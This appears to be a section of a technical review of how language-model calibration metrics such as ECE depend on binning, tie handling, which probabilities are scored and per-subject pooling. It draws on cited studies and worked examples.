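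Small differences in this paper should also be read with caution because some of its numbers conflict. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU is 0.082 in one table and 0.07 in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a reported AUROC of 0.79, but with the accuracies in the paper it could not exceed about 0.64 on any of the three datasets, because about two thirds of the model's answers have a confidence of 100 and are only slightly more accurate than the rest. The clustering is far too strong for such discrepancies to explain it.

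### Ties and equal-mass bins

GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 40.8% of the MMLU questions, or about 408 of the 1,000. Ten equal-mass bins should hold 100 answers each, so these answers cannot all fit in one bin. The evaluator can either let the bins have unequal sizes, which defeats their purpose, or split answers with the same confidence among several bins.

Splitting answers with the same confidence across bins makes the result depend on the order of the data. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 100 answers and 90 are right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. An evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, which leaves their order unchanged because they are all tied, and cuts the list into ten bins of ten. If each bin contains one wrong answer, the ECE is zero. If the wrong answers all come last, nine bins have a gap of 0.1 and one has a gap of 0.9, for an ECE of 0.18. A random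 order gives an ECE of about 0.066 on average.

Kong and colleagues use equal-mass bins whose sizes differ by at most one answer. Their original confidences are token probabilities, which seldom tie. But their method of correcting overconfidence first rounds each confidence to the nearest 0.01, so ties are more common in the corrected confidences. Dai and Wang give no rule for ties, which makes the large drop under equal-mass bins hard to interpret.

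Grouping answers by their exact stated confidence avoids the problem, because identical confidences always stay together. Every equal-width bin is a union of these groups, so GPT-5.2's exact-value ECE on MMLU must be at least the 0.102 that Dai and Wang found with twenty bins. The model used 23 distinct values on those questions. With that many groups and 1,000 answers, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of at most about 0.04 from chance alone. Pooling the values that occur only a few times can reduce this chance error.

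When confidence values cluster, the ECE is unstable because bin edges can fall between or on the popular values. Dai and Wang argue that the ECE becomes unreliable because clustering leaves most bins empty or nearly so, but empty bins add nothing to the ECE and nearly empty ones add little, since the formula weights each bin by its number of answers. Clustering makes it easier to measure calibration without bins, because each popular value has enough answers for a fairly precise estimate of accuracy.

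### Re-scoring in other studies

Zhou and colleagues tested how the number of bins affects the ECE on MMMLU, a human-translated version of MMLU. They used 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages and used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, with 5 to 25 equal-width bins, for LLaMA-3 and for Aya, a model built for many languages.

| Model and language | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins | 25 bins |
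|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, English | 3.21 | 4.61 | 5.04 | 5.58 | 6.07 |
| LLaMA-3, other languages | 17.87 | 23.12 | 23.27 | 22.83 | 23.13 |
| Aya, English | 19.90 | 20.66 | 20.34 | 21.72 | 21.34 |
| Aya, other languages | 25.93 | 26.77 | 27.45 | 28.26 | 28.27 |

LLaMA-3's ECE in English nearly doubles between 5 and 25 bins, but chance could account for almost all of the increase. A perfectly calibrated model with the same Brier score and 1,000 questions would have an expected ECE of up to 2.4 points with 5 bins and 5.3 points with 25. The difference of 2.9 points equals the increase in the table.

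In other languages, LLaMA-3's ECE rises by more than five points between 5 and 10 bins, which is too much to be chance. The five wide bins probably combined overconfident and underconfident answers. Beyond 10 bins the ECE is nearly flat, although it falls slightly between 10 and 20. Splitting bins in half cannot lower the ECE of the same answers, so something else must have differed between those two calculations.

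Aya's error changes little in relative terms when the bins change. Zhou and colleagues describe Aya as overconfident in all languages, and the choice of bins does not affect the ECE where the gaps between confidence and accuracy have the same sign.

Both models are better calibrated in English than in other languages with all five bin counts, so the paper's main conclusion does not depend on the number of bins. However, the gap for LLaMA-3 shrinks as bins are added. Its error in other languages is 5.6 times its error in English with 5 bins, 5.0 times with 10 and 3.8 times with 25, so the fivefold gap the paper reports is specific to ten bins. A ratio is especially sensitive to the number of bins when its denominator is a small error that consists largely of noise.

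*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* re-scored the Laya model before and after two corrections, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Temperature scaling divides the scores that a model converts into probabilities by a constant, making the probabilities more or less extreme. Isotonic regression here replaces each confidence with the accuracy on its fitted curve. The tutorial fitted both corrections separately for each decision type and averaged the resulting ECEs over the types.

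| Bins | Original | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.073 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.085 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.156 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| 10 equal-mass | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.091 |

The original error ranges from 0.133 to 0.156 depending on the binning rule. Temperature scaling ranks first under every rule, but it cuts the error by 49% with ten equal-width bins and by 35% with ten equal-mass bins.

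The random division of the data affected the ranking more than the bins did. The tutorial split the items into five parts and tested each correction on one part after fitting it on the other four, repeating this for every part so that no correction was tested on the items used to fit it. The table uses one such split. Over ten random splits, isotonic regression averaged 0.074 and temperature scaling 0.078, which reverses their order, although the difference is smaller than the variation between splits. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to the confidences, averaged 0.046 and came first, but on the split used in the table it scored 0.078, worse than temperature scaling. The comparison of bins covers only part of the ranking because it did not include Platt scaling.

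Kong and colleagues also found that their correction improved on the original model under every binning rule they reported, and under SmoothECE. Their method uses a model's base version, which is less accurate but often better calibrated, to correct the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen3-8B on a revised version of MMLU, it reduced the ten-bin ECE from 0.127 to 0.035. With a difference that large, changing the bins is unlikely to reverse the order.

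### A reversal caused by interpolation

Clustered confidences can also distort measures that have no bins. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé studied the area under the accuracy-rejection curve in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. To draw this curve, an evaluator rejects the answers below each possible confidence threshold and plots the accuracy of the rest. By convention, accuracy is 100% once every answer has been rejected.

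If many answers share the same confidence, the evaluator must reject all of them or none, which leaves wide gaps between the points on the curve. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next threshold. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always states the same confidence. The only points are 60% accuracy with nothing rejected and 100% with everything rejected. Linear interpolation gives an area under the curve of 0.8, although the confidence is useless for choosing which answers to reject. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.6, which is the accuracy without any rejection.

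Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five sources of confidence for Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets.

| Source of confidence | Linear area (rank) | Stepwise area (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence for the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
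| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Agreement among samples falls from first to last when the area is computed without straight lines between points. With only four samples, agreement has very few possible values, so those lines add the most to its area. Token probabilities have almost no ties, so their area does not change. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose token probabilities were unavailable, agreement fell from first to last of four measures.

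In the same study, Qwen3-32B's calibration error came from the general level of its confidences, not from their clustering on a few values. On SST-2, a set of 872 movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, the model stated only eight distinct confidences and gave 95% for more than half of the reviews. Merdjanovska and colleagues then computed an average confidence from the probabilities of all the digits the model could have written, instead of using only the digits it wrote. This raised the number of distinct values on SST-2 from 8 to 630, but the ECE over all four datasets barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234.

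### When bins change a number, a ranking or a sign

As long as bins keep identical confidences together, the ECE lies between the absolute overconfidence (the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy) and the exact-value ECE (computed with one bin per distinct confidence). If a paper reports mean confidence and accuracy next to its ECE, readers can therefore see how much the ECE depends on the bins.

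On the life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3 had a mean confidence of 79.8% and an accuracy of 53.0%. The difference of 0.268 equals its ECE of 0.267 apart from rounding, so merging bins would not change the ECE. GPT-o3 had a mean confidence of 54.1% and an accuracy of 54.2%, but an ECE of 0.029. Nearly all of that ECE comes from bins whose gaps have opposite signs, so using a single bin would reduce it to 0.001.

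The same range limits when changing the bins can reverse the ranking of two models. If one model's absolute overconfidence exceeds another's exact-value ECE, no such bins can make the first look better calibrated. If the models' ranges overlap, the choice of bins may determine which looks better. In Dai and Wang's results, for example, LLaMA-4-Maverick on the 0–20 scale and GPT-5.2 on the 0–100 scale both have an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins. LLaMA-4-Maverick has the lower ECE with twenty equal-width bins (0.089 against 0.102), but GPT-5.2 has the lower ECE with ten equal-mass bins (0.051 against 0.075).

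The multilingual results contain another reversal. With five bins, LLaMA-3 in languages other than English appears better calibrated than Aya in English, with errors of 17.87 and 19.90 points. With ten or more bins, it appears worse. Few readers would make this comparison or the previous one, since each changes the model together with the scale or the language. Comparing English with other languages within one model family is more natural, and some of those differences are small. Of the eight families in the multilingual study, Qwen3 had an error 1.6 points lower in English and Olmo3 had one 1.4 points higher. Zhou and colleagues report other bin counts only for LLaMA-3 and Aya, where the choice changed the difference between English and other languages by 3.9 and 1.1 points. A different bin count could plausibly reverse the direction of the difference for Qwen3 or Olmo3.

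The choice of bins can change whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident within a range of confidence, but not overall, because overall overconfidence is calculated without bins. In the example of three hundred answers, the model is underconfident by one percentage point at a stated 95%. A reliability diagram shows overconfidence of 1.5 points if those answers share a bin with the ones at 100%, and underconfidence of 3.5 points if they share a bin with the ones at 90%.

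## Scoring the chosen answer, every option, each class or each token

Even with fixed bins, calibration error depends on which of a model's probabilities the evaluator scores. The evaluator can score only the chosen answer, or can include the other options in one of several ways.

### Four standards of calibration

Suppose a question has $K$ options, the model assigns probability $p_k$ to option $k$, and $Y$ is the correct option. The model answers with the option $c$ that has the highest probability.

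| Standard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Top-answer | $P(Y=c \mid p_c=v)=v$ for every $v$ |
| Top-label | $P(Y=k \mid c=k,\; p_k=v)=v$ for every $k$ and $v$ |
| Class-wise | $P(Y=k \mid p_k=v)=v$ for every $k$ and $v$ |
| Full-vector | $P(Y=k \mid p_1=v_1,\dots,p_K=v_K)=v_k$ for every $k$ and every list of values |

The usual ECE checks top-answer calibration, which pools all predicted answers. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, proposed top-label calibration, which checks each predicted answer separately, because a user learns the answer as well as the confidence. In their example, a patient hears that disease D is the most likely diagnosis, with a probability of 0.6. Top-answer calibration means only that 60% of the diagnoses made at that confidence are right across all diseases. Suppose every patient is given a probability of 0.6. Half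 are told disease 1, and 20% of them have it, while the other half are told disease 2, and all of them have it. The top-answer ECE is zero, but the top-label ECE is 0.4. Pooling the two diseases cancels their errors, as pooling algebra and history did. Since pooling can cancel errors but never add to them, the top-answer ECE cannot exceed the top-label ECE when both use the same bins.

Class-wise calibration also covers the options that the model did not choose. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, measured it by computing an ECE for each class and averaging:

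$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_{m,k})-\text{conf}(B_{m,k})\bigr| ,$$

where $B_{m,k}$ contains the questions on which the probability of class $k$ falls in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}(B_{m,k})$ is the share of them on which $k$ is correct. In image recognition, a class is a category such as "cat". On a multiple-choice test, the classes are the letters A to D, so a difference between classes shows a preference for particular letters.

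Full-vector calibration is the strictest standard. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates one reason to want it with two image classifiers for a self-driving car. Both assign 0.9 to "no creature", but one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". The car might need to react differently to these outputs, but an evaluator who scores only the top answer treats them as identical.

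### Which standards imply others

Full-vector calibration implies the other three, and top-label calibration implies top-answer calibration. No other implication holds in general. Class-wise calibration, for example, does not guarantee that the chosen answers are calibrated. Consider a model that gives only two lists of probabilities, equally often:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list: probability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
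| First list: share correct | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second list: probability | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second list: share correct | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

Over both lists, A is correct 40% of the time and D 10% of the time, so how often each letter is correct matches its probability. But the model chooses A only on the first list, where A is correct 50% of the time at 40% confidence. Scoring every option and scoring only the chosen one cannot differ in this way at confidences above 50%, because an option with more than half of the probability is always chosen.

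A model can meet the top-label standard but not the class-wise one. For example, it could be right 70% of the time at 70% confidence, whichever letter it chose, but give the other 0.3 to an option that is never correct. Meeting both standards still does not guarantee full-vector calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-class classifier that produces six lists of probabilities, none of which matches the true chances. One list is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) when the true chances are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The errors cancel for each class and for each top label, so the classifier meets both standards.

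When there are only two classes, class-wise and full-vector calibration coincide, but top-answer calibration can differ from them, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues state that all three coincide. For example, a model might answer "yes" to half of a set of questions and "no" to the other half, always with 70% confidence. If its "yes" answers were right 80% of the time and its "no" answers 60%, its top-answer ECE would be zero, but its probability of "yes" would be too low by 0.10 in both halves.

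Full-vector calibration is hard to measure because it requires many questions for which the model gives nearly the same list of probabilities. If a model gives probabilities in tenths, there are 286 possible lists for four options, so 1,000 questions average fewer than four per list. Gupta and Ramdas consider full-vector calibration infeasible to verify with as few as four or five classes.

### How unchosen options dilute the error

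Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It always assigns a probability of 0.94 to its chosen option and 0.02 to each of the others, and 84 of its choices are right.

| Options | Number | Total probability | Correct | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 100 | 94 | 84 | 10 |
| Not chosen | 300 | 6 | 16 | −10 |

The ECE of the chosen answers is 10/100 = 0.10. If the evaluator pools all 400 probabilities, the ECE falls to (10 + 10)/400 = 0.05 because three quarters of the probabilities belong to unchosen options. Those probabilities are off by only 0.033, since they are low and nearly all the unchosen options are wrong. If the model treats all letters alike, the class-wise ECE is also 0.05.

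The two surpluses add up to zero because the probabilities for each question sum to 1 and exactly one option is correct. Signed overconfidence over all options is therefore zero for every model, however overconfident its chosen answers are. Suppose the chosen answers are overconfident by $g$ at every level, the unchosen options are all underconfident, and no bin contains both. The pooled ECE is then $2g/K$, where $K$ is the number of options. If the chosen answers are overconfident by ten points, the pooled ECE is 0.05 with four options, 0.02 with ten and 0.0002 with 1,000.

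Dividing the class-wise error by the number of classes can reverse a comparison between datasets. Gupta and Ramdas tested 50-layer networks on CIFAR-10, which has 10 image classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. The top-label ECE was 0.025 on CIFAR-10 and 0.118 on CIFAR-100, but the class-wise ECE was 0.0046 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0022 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 therefore had almost five times the top-label error but about half the class-wise error. Multiplying the class-wise errors by the number of classes gives 0.046 for CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for CIFAR-100, so CIFAR-100 again has the larger error.

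Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01. In the four-option example, a threshold of 0.03 would bring the error back to 0.10, but it would also discard the 16 correct options to which the model gave probabilities below 0.03.

Scoring every option suits models that sample their answers from their probabilities. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that class-wise calibration implies calibration over the pooled options. Pooled calibration in turn implies that the accuracy of sampled answers equals the average of $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is the accuracy predicted from the model's probabilities. Top-answer calibration does not guarantee this. In the example, the predicted accuracy of sampled answers is 88.5% and the actual accuracy is 79.3%.

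### Differences between classes in practice

On CIFAR-10, Gupta and Ramdas found that the top-label ECE was often two to three times the top-answer ECE. In one bin, the 50-layer network's average confidence of 0.545 nearly matched its overall accuracy. Within that bin, however, its accuracy was about 0.2 when it predicted one class and 0.9 when it predicted another.

Some of this is due to chance. About 92% of the 10,000 test images had a confidence above 0.9, so the other occupied bins held about 100 images each, or ten per predicted class. The formula for chance error gives an expected top-label ECE of roughly 0.01 with 15 bins for a perfectly calibrated network with such confidences, compared with the measured 0.025.

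Scoring by class can also change how well a correction seems to work. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated a CIFAR-10 classifier by replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on separate data. This cut the ordinary ECE by 71%, from 0.0245 to 0.0070, but cut a version computed separately for each class by only 30%, from 0.0301 to 0.0212. The correction pooled the classes, so it could not fix errors that differed between them.

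Temperature scaling has the same limitation because it adjusts all classes with one number. Kull and colleagues applied it to another CIFAR-10 network and ran a resampling test on the result. At a significance level of 0.01, the test did not reject top-answer calibration (p = 0.017), but it rejected class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001).

### Multiple-choice results from 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* is the best-known evidence that language models can be well calibrated. It tested Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. It gave them questions with lettered options and recorded the probability they assigned to each letter. On MMLU and the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-Bench, a large test collection, calibration generally improved with size, and the largest models were well calibrated. Showing the models worked examples improved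 calibration further.

The paper discussed in the opening section pools every option in its reliability diagrams. Its ECE also uses ten equal-mass bins but counts only the top answer, which gives a larger error than counting all options, according to the appendix. The reported ECE therefore avoids the dilution described above. The diagrams are harder to interpret. With four options, chosen answers make up only a quarter of the pooled probabilities, so most of the ten points mainly show how well the model recognizes wrong options.

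Measuring calibration for a single answer letter can matter, as one experiment shows. The researchers replaced the last option, D, of each MMLU question with "none of the above" and plotted calibration for D alone. D's calibration became much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose D too rarely.

### After post-training

The same paper briefly tested models trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. These models appeared badly miscalibrated, but temperature scaling with a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options, so the models still had much of the information they needed to be calibrated.

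Nakkiran and colleagues compared two kinds of post-training by testing three versions of the open model Mistral-7B on questions with written answers. One was the original model, one was trained to imitate example responses, and one was trained further by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Only the last was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their explanation that pretraining and imitation training use a proper score, while preference training does not. They note that OpenAI also reported that RLHF harmed calibration in GPT-4, but their own comparison covers only one family of models.

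### Calibration over the whole vocabulary

An evaluator can also score a model as a predictor of text, using the probability of every token in its vocabulary at every position. Class-wise calibration is impractical here because most tokens are rare. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, found that 30% of tokens never appeared in a test set of 5,000 sentences and another 41% appeared one to ten times. They therefore put the probabilities of all tokens in the same bins:

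$$\text{Full-ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m^*|}{N}\,\bigl|A_m^*-C_m^*\bigr| .$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions in the text, and $B_m^*$ contains every probability in bin $m$, whichever token it belongs to. $C_m^*$ is the mean of those probabilities, and $A_m^*$ is the share of them that belong to the token that came next.

Each position has one probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the weights add up to the vocabulary size instead of 1. This removes the dilution but puts Full-ECE on a different scale from ordinary ECE. In the four-option example, the formula gives 20/100 = 0.20. The theoretical definition in the same paper weights each probability by the chance that the model samples that token, which gives 0.096. The same ten-point overconfidence can therefore appear as 0.05, 0.096, 0.10 or 0.20.

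Liu and colleagues computed Full-ECE and class-wise ECE with seven numbers of bins from 5 to 500, on models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The standard deviation across bin counts was about 8% of the mean for Full-ECE and 41% to 45% for class-wise ECE. Full-ECE's stability does not rule out cancellation, because overconfidence in one token can offset underconfidence in another however narrow the bins are. Liu and colleagues also report that Full-ECE fell steadily as Baichuan-2 7B trained, and they count this in its favor because a good metric should improve with capability. This argument is circular, because it assumes that calibration improves with capability, which Full-ECE should help to determine.

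A model can be well calibrated on tokens but poorly calibrated on answers. Most tokens in a text have little to do with whether an answer is right, so errors on the few tokens that determine the answer barely affect the average. A token-calibrated model also predicts what texts say, which may be false. If 30% of texts complete a sentence with a popular misconception, the model gives that misconception a probability of 30%.

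First-token probabilities also depend on how the model words its answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France starts its answer with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's" 30% and "The" 20%, and always names Paris. Its highest first-token probability is 0.5, even though it gives the same answer every time. Multiple-choice questions with lettered options avoid this problem because the whole answer is one token.

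### Merging answers by meaning

For open-ended questions, the groups of replies that Nakkiran and colleagues merge by meaning serve as the classes. If $B(z)$ is the meaning of reply $z$, the probability of meaning $k$ is

$$\pi(k)=\sum_{z:\,B(z)=k}P(z) ,$$

and the model's confidence is the largest $\pi(k)$. The evaluator estimates it by sampling. If ten replies contain "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" once and "Lyon" twice, the most common wording has a share of 0.4 but the most common meaning has a share of 0.8.

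Merging answers never lowers the confidence, so the merging rule is also a pooling decision. A rule that treats "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different answers makes a model look less confident, while a rule that merges answers with different meanings makes it look more confident. When a question has several correct answers, the correct replies are also split among classes.

Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies per question and used another language model to merge them when simple text matching was not enough. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fixed the width of SmoothECE at 0.05, which makes it closer to an ordinary binned ECE.

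Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when their answers were a word or a sentence long. Their calibration showed no relationship with model size, unlike in the multiple-choice results from 2022. When instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, they were usually overconfident.

The models trained only on text became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 replies. Part of this underconfidence comes from the definitions, because confidence is the share of replies that give the most common answer, while accuracy is how often that answer is right.

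The proposed explanation is based on the training loss. If a model's most likely answers each had a probability of 70% but only 60% of them were right, making them less likely would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over merged answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They conjecture that training makes such an adjustment only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write, which is difficult when the answer depends on a long calculation.

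To test this, they gave five models small add-ons trained to predict that distribution directly from the question. Across 15 combinations of model and answering style, calibration error was generally lower where the distribution was easier to predict. They do not expect full-vector calibration, because the model would have to learn far too many adjustments.

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method, Sem-ECE, to five commercial models. They also drew 50 replies per question, used GPT-5.4 to merge them by meaning, and computed the ECE with ten equal-width bins.

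They point out that choosing the most common answer and measuring its share on the same replies exaggerates confidence. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one has an average share of 0.62 in ten replies and 0.56 in fifty, although its true probability is 0.5. Their alternative is to choose the answer from 25 replies and measure its share in the other 25, averaging over ten random splits. The table compares both versions with stated confidence on SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and PopQA (questions about obscure subjects).

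| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, same replies | ECE, held-out replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SimpleQA | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5.4, HLE | 10.1% | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4, PopQA | 39.9% | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SimpleQA | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, HLE | 20.5% | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, PopQA | 50.5% | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.389 |

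The held-out version gave the lower error in all 15 combinations of model and test, and the lowest of the three in 12. This does not make it the more accurate measure, because the held-out share is too low on average, which makes an overconfident model look better. The share is too low because the answer chosen from the 25 replies is sometimes not the model's most likely one. As the number of replies grew, the two versions approached the same value from opposite sides. They never differed by more than 0.02 in the reported results, so the choice between them matters much less than the choice between agreement and stated confidence.

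Binning cannot explain the large errors either. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement of 0.835 and an accuracy of 0.482. The difference of 0.353 equals its ECE on the same replies, so underconfidence in some bins did not offset overconfidence in others. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration on SimpleQA for models without post-training, using the same number of replies and nearly the same definition of confidence. The contrast is consistent with post-training harming calibration, but the two studies used different models and prompts.

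## Calibration measured separately by subject, language and type of question

In the invented example of algebra and history, pooling hid an error of 0.10 in each subject. Li and colleagues gave the first detailed evidence of the same effect in a real language model. They measured the ECE of LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model from Meta, on MMLU as a whole and on each of its 57 subjects. The ECE was lower for the whole test than for most subjects. They also found that a mix of five subjects had an ECE of 0.02, while each of the five had a higher ECE on its own. Virology had the highest, 250% above the mix, or about 0.07.

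Li and colleagues attribute the difference to cancellation between subjects, but chance error is also larger in a single subject than on the whole test.

### The chance baseline for MMLU subjects

Professional law has 1,534 test questions, but most MMLU subjects have between 100 and 400. The table applies the earlier formula for chance error to a model that is perfectly calibrated in every subject, with equal-mass bins and confidences near 0.7.

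| Set of questions | Number | Expected ECE, 5 bins | Expected ECE, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.082 | 0.116 |
| Virology | 166 | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| High school macroeconomics | 390 | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Whole test | 14,042 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

The expected error is three times as high in professional law as on the whole test, and twelve times as high in abstract algebra. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have a lower ECE on the whole test than in nearly every subject, so the pattern Li and colleagues found for LLaMA-65B is not, by itself, evidence of cancellation.

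The same is true of the five-subject mix. An ECE of 0.07 in virology is about what a perfectly calibrated model would get on 166 questions. Confidences closer to 0 or 1 would lower that expected value, but not by enough to make 0.07 unusual.

### What the larger samples show

Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that small samples can make the MMLU curves jagged, and say their results on a second dataset, XNLI, confirm the finding with larger samples. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It covers ten genres in 15 languages, giving 150 domains of up to 750 examples each. At that size, chance would produce an ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 with ten bins.

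The XNLI results come from an experiment on correcting confidence. Li and colleagues created thousands of "slices", random mixtures of domains such as 80% biology and 20% history. They trained a small language model to read 20 questions from a slice, without the answers, and predict how accurate the main model would be above each of ten confidence thresholds. They used the predicted curve to correct the main model's confidence on that slice. The table compares this method with two corrections that treat all slices alike: a single temperature and a single curve fitted to the pooled questions. Each number is the average ECE over 2,000 test slices.

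| Model and questions | No correction | One temperature | One curve | Slice-specific curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI domains absent from training | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.074 |

On XNLI, a single correction curve for all slices achieved 0.010 of the 0.014 improvement. If the same correction helps most slices, their errors must be in the same direction, and such errors do not cancel when an evaluator pools the slices. The XNLI results therefore confirm that PaLM2-Large was miscalibrated on narrower sets of questions, but they provide little evidence that pooling had hidden the problem.

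The results for LLaMA-65B on MMLU are better evidence that calibration really differs between subjects. The model's average error of 0.109 is about twice what chance would produce on 500 questions. The slice-specific correction reduced it to 0.074, while neither uniform correction brought it below 0.099. Some of this gain may still come from chance. Li and colleagues kept the 20 sample questions of each test slice out of training, but do not say whether they also kept out the slice's other questions. If those questions appeared in training, the correction could have learned accidental patterns in them. This problem does not affect the XNLI domains absent from training, where the slice-specific curve improved on the uniform one by only 0.003.

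A second test used the same predicted curves to choose a confidence threshold above which PaLM2-Large would be right at least 90% of the time. A single threshold for all MMLU questions met the target in 64% of slices, compared with 85% for slice-specific thresholds. Most of that advantage came from the training, which penalized overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates. With equal penalties, the slice-specific thresholds met the target in 68% of slices.

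Differences in calibration between MMLU subjects are nonetheless real for at least some models. GPT-3's confidence and accuracy differed by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects. Even with 100 questions, the standard error of the accuracy is at most 5 points, so chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large. Comparing subject ECEs with a pooled ECE doesn't show how much of the difference comes from cancellation. Signed gaps for each subject, with their standard errors, would help show this.

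### Questions with several right answers

Large groups of equal size avoid most of the chance problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACE, a test of 12,000 questions in six domains, including awards, political offices and rivers. Each domain has 500 questions with one correct answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six. The wording stays nearly constant within a domain. For example, "Name one person who received this award between these two years" has more correct answers if the years are further apart.

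The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-70B in percent, with overconfidence in parentheses. Agreement is based on 20 sampled replies. For the true-or-false check, the evaluator shows the model its own answer and reads the probability the model assigns to "True".

| | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement | 51.3 (+3.3) | 48.9 (−6.5) | 40.2 (−19.7) | 35.9 (−25.8) |
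| Token probability | 77.6 (+29.6) | 76.4 (+21.0) | 73.0 (+13.1) | 71.0 (+9.3) |
| True-or-false check | 79.2 (+31.2) | 79.0 (+23.6) | 76.8 (+16.9) | 75.4 (+13.7) |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 (+46.8) | 94.7 (+39.3) | 93.1 (+33.2) | 92.3 (+30.6) |

When confidence is measured by agreement, the model is slightly overconfident on questions with one correct answer and strongly underconfident on questions with six. Each column covers 3,000 questions, so the standard error of the accuracy is below one point. On a test with 89% single-answer questions and 11% six-answer questions, the model would show no overall overconfidence, while on an equal mix of the four kinds it would be underconfident by about 12 points.

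Agreement falls because correct replies split among different answers. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. If 12 of 20 replies name ibuprofen, six name acetaminophen and two are wrong, the most common answer has a share of 0.6, although 90% of the replies are right. This definition of confidence counts a second correct answer as disagreement, so the low share does not mean that the model is uncertain that ibuprofen is correct.

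The definition explains only part of the change, however. For every source of confidence in the table, overconfidence falls by at least 16 points as the number of correct answers rises from one to six. This is mainly because accuracy increases when more of the model's possible answers count as right. The increase in accuracy accounts for 13.7 points of the fall, which is nearly all of it for stated confidence, since stated confidence barely changes.

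Agreement fell more for more capable models within the same family. It fell by 15.4 points for LLaMA-3.1-70B and 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and by 17.5 for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4o mini. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models can give more of the correct answers and so alternate among them. Someone comparing model sizes on such questions could therefore mistake a wider range of correct answers for underconfidence.

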